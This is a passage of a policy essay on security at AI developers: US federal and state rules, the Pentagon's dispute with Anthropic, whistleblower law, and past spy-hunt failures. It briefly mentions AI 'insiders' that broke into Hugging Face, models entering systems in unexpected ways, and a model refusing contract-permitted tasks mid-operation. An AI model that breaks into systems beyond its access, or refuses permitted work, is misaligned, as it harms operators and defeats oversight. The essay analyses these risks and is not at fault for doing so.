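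The state laws also protect some employees who report dangers. Illinois's SB 315 could impose further duties on developers. The state penalties would do little to deter a large developer, since $1 million is small beside the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Publishing the framework may have more effect, because journalists and customers can compare it with what the company does.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

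The federal government has relied on agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that let developers choose whether to submit their models for safety reviews. The order indicated that some benchmarks would stay confidential, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline, but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Hiding test questions makes sense because a developer could train its model to pass them, but it is less clear why the public can't know who has read the framework.

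Developers also had reason to doubt that the scheme was voluntary. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic complained of an inconsistent approach. Partly in response, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator in which AI companies would have a significant say, like the one through which American brokers police themselves.

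At the end of September Trump signed what he called a "morally binding" accord with leading technology companies. On 4 October he confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is well placed to share the warnings developers want, because he oversees the agencies that hold them. But his stated priority is being first: "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

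The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days, so if the period runs from that meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. The charter gives it the job of reviewing how companies report breaches to the government and suggesting improvements under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees: reporting and response, led by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; critical infrastructure, led by Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and law enforcement, led by Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

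The task force's leaders told companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't in itself illegal, though a company might break the law if it misled customers about controls it didn't have.

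The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. The companies also agreed to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date.

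These milestones mainly concern models that misbehave. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which would help against AI insiders like those that broke into Hugging Face. But as the White House describes the milestones, a developer could meet every deadline and still guard its weights poorly against human thieves. The auditor will also work for the company it is checking. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors must follow detailed standards set by a third party.

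### When a developer calls the FBI

OpenAI's own staff found the recording device in the company's conference room, and the company referred the matter to the FBI, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan nine days after the device was found. Prosecutors say they later found hundreds of recordings on his own computer, which OpenAI, as his employer, would generally have had no right to search.

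A company that calls the FBI also loses control of what happens next. Three days after prosecutors unsealed the complaint, Clayton told CNBC that the case showed how far people would go to take America's lead in AI. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that he didn't call the case state-sponsored. Even so, he had turned an allegation about one employee into an argument about national policy long before any trial.

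A developer that suspects an employee of theft should still call the FBI. If it handles the matter privately, the employee can leave quietly and use the same methods at the next company. But the developer should report only what it has found and leave out guesses about motive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government is also a customer, and a serious dispute between the United States and an AI developer began in a contract negotiation. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the designation formal four days later,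 on 3 March.

The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one supply chain risk designation of the company was legally invalid and amounted to unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She wrote that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. She saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

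On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law behind that designation covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage" a product, secretly add functions to it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

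This is close to the usual definition of an insider, which also ignores intention. Anthropic had access to something the Pentagon relied on and could have used that access to make it fail. If a model refuses an order halfway through an operation, having admirable reasons for the refusal does not help the commander.

However, the definition of an insider only identifies who could do harm, not whether they are likely to or whether excluding them is the right response. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm asks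 whether, on that reasoning, a cloud provider would become a security risk by threatening to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The Pentagon had a good case for not buying Claude, since any customer may turn down a product that won't do what it wants. It could have chosen another supplier. Its case for the designation was weaker, because the designation also binds contractors who may be happy with Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic had stated those restrictions openly, and punishing it for them gives other developers a reason to keep theirs quiet. If they did, the Pentagon would be less able to predict what its software will do.

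There is also some evidence that the security argument came after the decision. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, told the court that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". They pointed to the four days between the announcement and the determination, and to the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. The majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Both explanations could be partly true, since Hegseth may have been angry about the criticism and also worried about the model.

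*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supports the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and cites the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. Those statements are about frontier models in general, so they are a poor reason to single out one company that makes them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in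 three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and courts refuse most such requests. For now both rulings stand, and other federal departments may still use Claude.

### Keeping people and models at home

China has tried to stop its AI experts from taking secrets abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal how much progress Chinese companies had made, or that the United States might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. The Information reported around the same time that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

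A travel limit protects against some dangers. A researcher who stays in Hangzhou can't tell a stranger about her work at a conference in San Francisco, and American agents will find it harder to approach her. But she can still disclose her work in a message, and she no longer hears what foreign colleagues say about theirs. The limit also gives her a reason to leave for good the next time she gets her passport back. An American developer that wanted the same protection could brief its staff before they travel and give them clean laptops, with much smaller drawbacks.

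Governments may want to keep models within their borders, as well as people. Developers have reportedly been asked to withhold models from British government testers. These testers mostly need to query a model and don't need a copy of its weights, so the main secrets at risk are what the model can do and how to defeat its safeguards. Those findings could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But testers from another government are less likely to share the US government's hopes for the model, so excluding the British would remove a check for a fairly small gain in secrecy.

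### How closely governments should be involved

Closer state involvement would improve a developer's defences through measures such as warnings, realistic test attacks by government hackers and better vetting. Nevo goes further and proposes SL5 data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, somewhat like the Energy Department's national laboratories. He thinks the necessary security is unlikely without government support, and he is probably right given what SL5 requires.

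A developer that kept its model weights in a government-owned data centre would depend on the government for access to them. If Anthropic had kept its weights in a Pentagon data centre in February 2026, Hegseth could have threatened to cut off that access, which is much worse than losing a customer. The company might then have accepted uses of its model that it thought wrong. Some people would welcome this because the government, unlike Anthropic's chief executive, is elected. But a government that wants to overrule a developer can pass a law, which the public can read and a court can review, so it shouldn't gain the same power by accident through a security programme.

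Dependence can also make security worse. Michael's committee is designing the system developers will use to give early warning of breaches, and he is a senior official of the department that Anthropic is fighting in court. Even if he treats every report fairly, Anthropic's lawyers will have to consider how each one might look in that lawsuit. The same problem arises in aviation, where pilots might hide mistakes from the agency that licenses them. American pilots can therefore send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. AI developers could likewise report breaches to an agency that neither buys their models nor punishes them, with an exception for serious crimes.

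Openness would probably suffer too. The public may learn little even about a voluntary scheme, as the undisclosed testing framework shows. If more of a developer's work becomes classified, academics, journalists and foreign testers will see less of it, and a mistaken threat assessment may last longer because the people who could correct it haven't read it. RAND's list of breaches shows that governments can't perfectly protect secrets either, and a single archive of every developer's weaknesses would attract the world's most capable attackers.

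Warnings about foreign recruiters, criminal investigations and tests by government hackers give the government almost no control over a developer, provided that the findings go only to people who need them. Developers should want all three now. Government ownership of the data centre takes away much more of the developer's independence, and makes sense only for a model whose theft would be so harmful that nothing weaker than SL5 is acceptable. Even then, the contract should specify what happens if the two sides disagree about how to use the model, and should guarantee the developer access to its weights while a court decides.

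## Leaks, dissent and whistleblowing

Governments learn about a developer's security mostly from the developer itself, but an employee may know of a weakness that her managers haven't noticed or would rather not report. If she tells somebody, she uses her authorised access to send information where her employer may not want it to go, as a spy does. The usual definition of an insider ignores intention, so it covers both her and the spy.

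### One memo, several possible readers

Suppose an engineer discovers that 400 people can copy the weights of an unreleased model, although her company promised in its published safety framework to limit access to 20. She writes a three-page memo that names the servers and explains how someone could take the weights. Whether this is dissent, whistleblowing or a leak depends mostly on where she sends the memo.

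| | Who receives it | What it contains | Common motives | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | A rival or a foreign state | Whatever the recipient can use | Money, loyalty, fear | None |
| Leaker | A journalist or the public | Anything confidential, from gossip to evidence of danger | Vanity, anger, public interest | Little |
| Critic | Anyone who will listen | Opinions and facts that aren't secret | Disagreement | Some, though a contract may restrict it |
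| Whistleblower | A regulator, or somebody inside who can fix the problem | Evidence of lawbreaking or serious danger | Public interest, sometimes resentment | The most, within limits |

Motive is the least useful of these tests. Even if the engineer wrote her memo because she missed a promotion, 400 people can still copy the weights. Klaus Fuchs was a spy even though he gave the Soviet Union the secrets of the atomic bomb out of conviction. The categories also overlap. An engineer who goes to a newspaper after a regulator ignores her is both a leaker and, in the ordinary sense of the word, a whistleblower.

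A harder case is an engineer who sends her memo to two members of the company's board without asking her manager. The directors oversee the people who run the company, so they need to know whether those people protect its most valuable asset. The memo also hasn't left the company, so she is neither a spy nor a leaker, and she is an internal whistleblower if her evidence is good. The company could fairly complain if she used a private email account or attached a secret training method that the directors didn't need. But going over her manager's head is at most a breach of office etiquette, and treating it as a security offence would spare managers discomfort without protecting any secrets.

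### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his account, given in a June 2024 podcast interview. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly called it helpful, and sent it to a couple of board members only after a break-in to the company's messaging system a few weeks later.

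He says that the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, that the leaders were very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him a formal warning. According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, he also says that human resources called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive".

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI reportedly pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He says OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He also says that a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal, and that OpenAI told him a separate memo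 he had written about security was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer. In July 2024 it told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised didn't lead to his departure. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi found the story troubling if true, but warned readers that they had heard only Aschenbrenner's side and couldn't know what he had left out. That is still mostly true, because the detailed account is his and OpenAI has published little beyond a denial.

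The memo and the brainstorming document need separate judgements. Sending the memo to the board was legitimate for the reasons above, even if its tone was bad or some of its claims were wrong. The brainstorming document left the company, so OpenAI had a reason to ask about it. Whether it was a leak depends on what it said and on whether OpenAI tolerated other people doing the same. OpenAI could also have had two reasons for firing him, one of them fair. But if he would only have been warned had he not sent the memo, OpenAI punished him partly for telling its directors about a weakness, and any colleague who heard about it had a good reason not to tell them about the next one.

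### Promises not to criticise

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested shares and that the threat should never have been in its documents. Within about a week the company dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

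A non-disparagement clause like this one does very little for security. Someone who says "my old managers were careless with the weights" breaks the clause without revealing a method or password. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers the servers' names. The clause adds protection for the company's reputation by silencing the people who know most about its mistakes.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four still working there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, whereas many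 AI risks involve no illegal act.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked developers to commit to four things. A developer shouldn't forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested pay. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. It should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets. And it shouldn't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

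The last demand is the difficult one. The signatories accept that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, if one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But the letter seems to let the employee decide whether the process is adequate and whether it has failed. Going public could be a reasonable last resort for a complaint about a dangerous product. It is much riskier for a complaint about security, because an article that warns the public by explaining how to copy the weights also shows thieves how to do it.

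### What the law protects

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report certain dangers or violations. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's rules for AI developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

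A large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a violation to the authorities, whatever their job.

Her legal protection would be weaker if the framework had made no such specific promise. She would then have to be a covered employee and show a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that a cyberattack under human direction doesn't count, however large. So if thieves might use the stolen model as a hacking tool, an obvious use for it, her warning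 may fall outside the law.

A warning about stolen training methods is weaker still. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, but there is no equivalent duty for training methods, which were the subject of half of Aschenbrenner's complaint. A fall in the company's share value doesn't count as damage either.

The law has other gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

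A lawsuit by the employee would worry the company more. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule suits disputes like Aschenbrenner's, in which the employer may have had more than one reason for the dismissal. If he could have proved what he says OpenAI told him, OpenAI would have struggled to meet that standard. But he left long before the law existed, and even if it had applied at the time, he would first have had to show that it covered him and his memo.

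In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, and reports can be anonymous. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports about the Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and, as LawAI notes, whistleblowers' relatives, which matters in an industry where both members of a couple often work for AI companies. Poor protection of weights can breach the Act, so the engineer's memo would be a suitable report. But the directive applies only to suspected breaches, and it probably gives little practical help to someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

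The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is the US proposal best suited to security warnings. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security lapses that might let someone, including a foreign state, steal AI technology. They wouldn't need to show 50 deaths to qualify. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November.

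Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state AI laws. If the bill removed California's duties on developers without replacing them with equally specific ones, staff would have fewer violations to report.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press, and someone worried about conduct that is dangerous but legal can't safely rely on it.

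### Whether security silences warnings

The case against tight security is that each measure makes it harder to report problems. Compartments reduce the number of people who could notice a problem, and access logs record who opened the evidence. If only five people know about a flaw, their manager can probably guess which of them made an anonymous complaint about it. Staff who have had training about spies may also hesitate to discuss their work with outsiders, including officials who are entitled to ask.

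Defenders of security can argue that a warning only needs to reach someone who can act on it. A confidential channel to a regulator or an independent body lets an employee give that warning without making sensitive details, such as server names, public. It also makes leaks less likely, because an employee who can otherwise turn only to her managers or a journalist may well choose the journalist.

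This reply is convincing for security flaws but less so for disagreements about policy, such as whether a developer should release a risky model. A regulator with no power over that decision can only file the complaint, and the public has a reasonable claim to hear the argument. William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which could help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). A developer could guard its trade secrets closely and let staff speak more freely about the rest. This distinction is imperfect, since a description of a model's safeguards may have no commercial value and still help somebody defeat them.

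### A channel that staff would use

The engineer's memo can help only if someone who receives it understands it. LawAI says California's attorney general and emergency office need specialist expertise to judge such reports. They may also lack the power to act. The attorney general has no clear mandate where no law has been broken, and it is unclear whether the emergency office can compel a company to change anything.

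The channel also has to be independent of the people it might embarrass. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal process, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to all directors except those the complaint accuses. That would have given Aschenbrenner's concerns a regular route to the board. But LawAI notes that the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run the process. Nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and the state's channels don't have to guarantee anonymity. New York's attorney general has since opened a secure portal for confidential complaints about AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

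A whistleblower's anonymity conflicts with a security team's ordinary work. If an engineer copies 50 files to support her report, the logs will look the same as if she were stealing them, and the team would be negligent not to investigate. She shouldn't have to copy anything. She could tell the regulator which records to ask for, and the regulator could demand them from the company along with enough others to hide which ones she had identified. The secrets would then stay on the company's systems until an authorised official with a safe place to store them collected them.

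A whistleblower who has complained to a regulator should be free to take the complaint to an independent body if the regulator has done nothing after, say, 90 days, and to the public if that fails too. Security researchers often follow a similar rule when they find a flaw in somebody else's software. She could tell a newspaper that hundreds of people can copy the weights, but leave out which servers hold them.

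## False suspicion in earlier secret programmes

A security team that finds 50 copied files can't tell at first whether it has found a whistleblower, a thief or someone doing their job. American agencies have faced this uncertainty since the 1940s, and in several well-documented cases they settled on the wrong person or accused someone of far more than they could prove. Real spies were active in most of these cases, so investigators usually had good reason to look for one.

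### J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than many American officials had expected. A few months later Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying at the laboratory Oppenheimer had run. In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently directed the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent.

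Most of the evidence against Oppenheimer was old. His wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes it supported. In early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but waited months to report the approach and then gave security officers a false account of it. Borden also held Oppenheimer's later opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him, but nobody had evidence that Oppenheimer had given away a secret.

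The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could read classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reporting them to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

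The board found Oppenheimer loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among its reasons. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented, noting that the commission had known most of the damaging information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. On 29 June the commission voted four to one against him, citing defects of character and his associations. Henry Smyth, its only scientist, dissented. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have ended his access by letting it lapse.

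Oppenheimer never regained his clearance, and died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision against him. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". This criticism concerns the procedure, and a fair board might still have denied him clearance.

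There was a respectable case for withdrawing Oppenheimer's clearance, because he had lied to security officers about an attempt to recruit him. General Groves, who had cleared him during the war, testified that he wouldn't do so under the law as it stood in 1954. In *Spies* (2009), the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev concluded from notes on Soviet files that Oppenheimer had secretly been a Communist Party member but had not been a spy. So the investigators were probably right that he had hidden something, but Borden was wrong that it was spying.

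The government lost the advice of Oppenheimer, who understood nuclear weapons as well as anyone alive. The larger harm, though harder to measure, was that any scientist asked whether a weapon was a good idea now had a reason to give the answer officials wanted, because the board's majority had counted Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb against him.

### James Angleton and Yuri Nosenko

By the early 1960s the Soviet KGB had placed agents high in several Western intelligence services. One was Kim Philby of British intelligence, a friend of James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies). In December 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected to the United States. His information helped expose real spies in Britain and France. He also said that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA who had worked in Germany and whose name probably began with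 K. He said Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him.

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, had offered the CIA information in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He seemed to fit the prediction. He said the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before shooting President Kennedy. This claim was suspiciously convenient for Moscow. Nosenko had also lied about his rank and about a telegram ordering him home.

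The CIA locked him up in April 1964 without charge or trial and held him for 1,277 days, much of that time in a windowless cell it had built for him. He never confessed to being a plant. The agency's Soviet division ran the prison, under David Murphy and his deputy, Tennent Bagley. Angleton's staff did not, but an internal study from the 1970s, which the CIA released in 2019, finds that Angleton had a great deal of influence on both men.

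The study is scathing about their methods. Bagley called his technique "mirror reading", but the study found no definition of it in the thousands of pages he and his staff left behind. Its effect is clear from the case of two Soviet diplomats, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev at UNESCO in Paris. Nosenko, an old friend of both, urged the CIA to try to recruit them. Both drank too much, had had marital trouble and enjoyed life in the West. Other sources had also independently mentioned Suslov, which would normally have made him a better prospect. But in a July 1964 memo, the division treated this as support for the suspicion "that he is being offered to us".

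Intelligence officers usually trust a report more when an independent source confirms it. Golitsyn's theory implied that the KGB controlled every source. If so, no source was independent, and agreement between two of them showed only how well Moscow had coordinated the lie. The CIA study says this "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". The theory also survived because hardly anyone could examine it. Angleton preferred talking to writing, showed his full evidence to very few people, and never had his staff write a complete report on a threat he considered enormous. After he left, analysts could review his staff's files, and the study says their work consistently failed to support his central claims.

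Inside the CIA, the search for Golitsyn's agent damaged the careers of several officers. Peter Karlow, who fitted Golitsyn's description because he had served in Germany and his surname began with K, had to leave in 1963. Paul Garbler, the agency's first station chief in Moscow, was sent to Trinidad. In *Molehunt* (1992), the journalist David Wise describes how they and a third officer, Richard Kovich, eventually won compensation. Congress had provided for this in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980), for staff whose careers had suffered from unfounded doubts about their loyalty. The CIA cleared Nosenko sooner. It accepted him as genuine in the late 1960s, hired him as a consultant and later compensated him.

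Angleton had been counterintelligence chief for 20 years when the CIA dismissed him in December 1974, according to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*. The dismissal came at almost the same time as The New York Times reported on alleged CIA spying on Americans. Four years later, the agency was still working out what he had done, and it asked a veteran officer, Cleveland Cram, to write a history of the Counterintelligence Staff, according to The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018).

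According to the CIA study, nobody knows how many more agents the agency might have gained without this suspicion. Nearly all of its best Soviet sources before 1970 had volunteered, the study found, so treating volunteers as probable plants threatened its main supply. Senior officers thought the theory had set their work back by years. But there was time to examine only a few cases for the study, which was written after Angleton's side had lost.

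Angleton's defenders have some evidence on their side. The KGB did run deceptions, and Golitsyn had been right about real spies. The clue about Germany also seems to have referred to a real agent, Igor Orlov, though he was a contract employee in Berlin with far less access than Angleton feared. In *Spy Wars* (2007), Bagley was still arguing that Nosenko's story contained too many contradictions for an honest man. It was reasonable to doubt Nosenko in 1964, but it is much harder to defend keeping him in a cell for three and a half years when no answer he gave could have cleared him.

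### Aldrich Ames and the reaction against Angleton

A little over ten years after Angleton left, the CIA did have a Soviet agent in its ranks. Aldrich Ames, who worked in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. Over the next two years the CIA lost essentially all of its Soviet sources. Ten of them were executed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

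Ames made very little effort to hide. He slept at his desk after long lunches and carried secret documents out of headquarters in bags. He bought a $540,000 house in cash on a salary of less than $70,000. In November 1989 a colleague who knew that his wife's family wasn't rich reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the one investigator on the case found three large transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When the investigator came back, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads.

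In April 1991 Ames passed a polygraph test, his second since he had started spying. A thorough CIA background investigation had already raised questions about his spending, but the agency didn't give the examiners the results. That year a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 people with access to the lost cases and chose 29 of them, including Ames, for closer attention. No one noticed until August 1992 that he had been depositing money after meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, and he died in prison in January 2026 (Associated Press, *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies*, 2026).

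Many people have blamed Angleton for this delay. They say that officers who remembered the 1960s no longer wanted to hunt for spies among their colleagues, so the search for the real spy got too few people and too little attention. The CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, partly agreed. His report on the case says that counterintelligence had "not recovered its legitimacy since the excesses" of Angleton, but adds that the "Angleton Syndrome" had become a canard that people used to play down the importance of counterintelligence.

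Both of Hitz's statements are plausible. A decade of false alarms would make sensible people distrust the next one, and it would also give an excuse to managers who already disliked being checked. But there is no record of an inquiry that somebody refused or cut short because of Angleton, and much of what went wrong can be explained without him. The agency tolerated heavy drinking, its security office and counterintelligence centre didn't share what they knew, and the investigators lost more than a year to a defector's tip that they eventually judged unreliable. The memory of Angleton probably helps to explain why the first task force, in 1986, had only four officers, but not why nobody covered for an investigator who was away on a training course.

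The two failures are also less like opposites than they seem, because investigating Ames did not require a theory like Angleton's. Angleton had an elaborate theory of a grand Soviet design and never found a spy who fit it. A colleague of Ames had reported something specific and easy to check, and a few letters to Ames's banks in 1990 could have settled it.

### Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

After Ames was arrested, some of the losses remained unexplained. In 1989 somebody had warned the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, an American diplomat, and Ames hadn't known about the case. FBI investigators correctly concluded that there was another spy.

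The investigators listed the people who had known about Bloch and came to suspect Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whose own work had uncovered Bloch's Soviet contact. When they searched Kelley's home, they found a map of a park in Virginia on which he had marked his jogging route, and they thought the marks showed places for leaving packages for the Russians. Kelley took a polygraph test without knowing why, and passed. The FBI then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to tell him that he was about to be arrested and offer to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit the next day, as an innocent officer would, but the investigators decided that he was an exceptionally disciplined spy.

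In August 1999 investigators accused Kelley directly and questioned his family, including a daughter who also worked at the CIA. The agency put him on leave for about a year and a half. The suspicion ended when the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer for the KGB's file on the spy. The file contained a tape of the spy's voice. Investigators expected to hear Kelley but recognised Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had been selling secrets on and off since 1979. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001. Kelley received an apology and returned to work.

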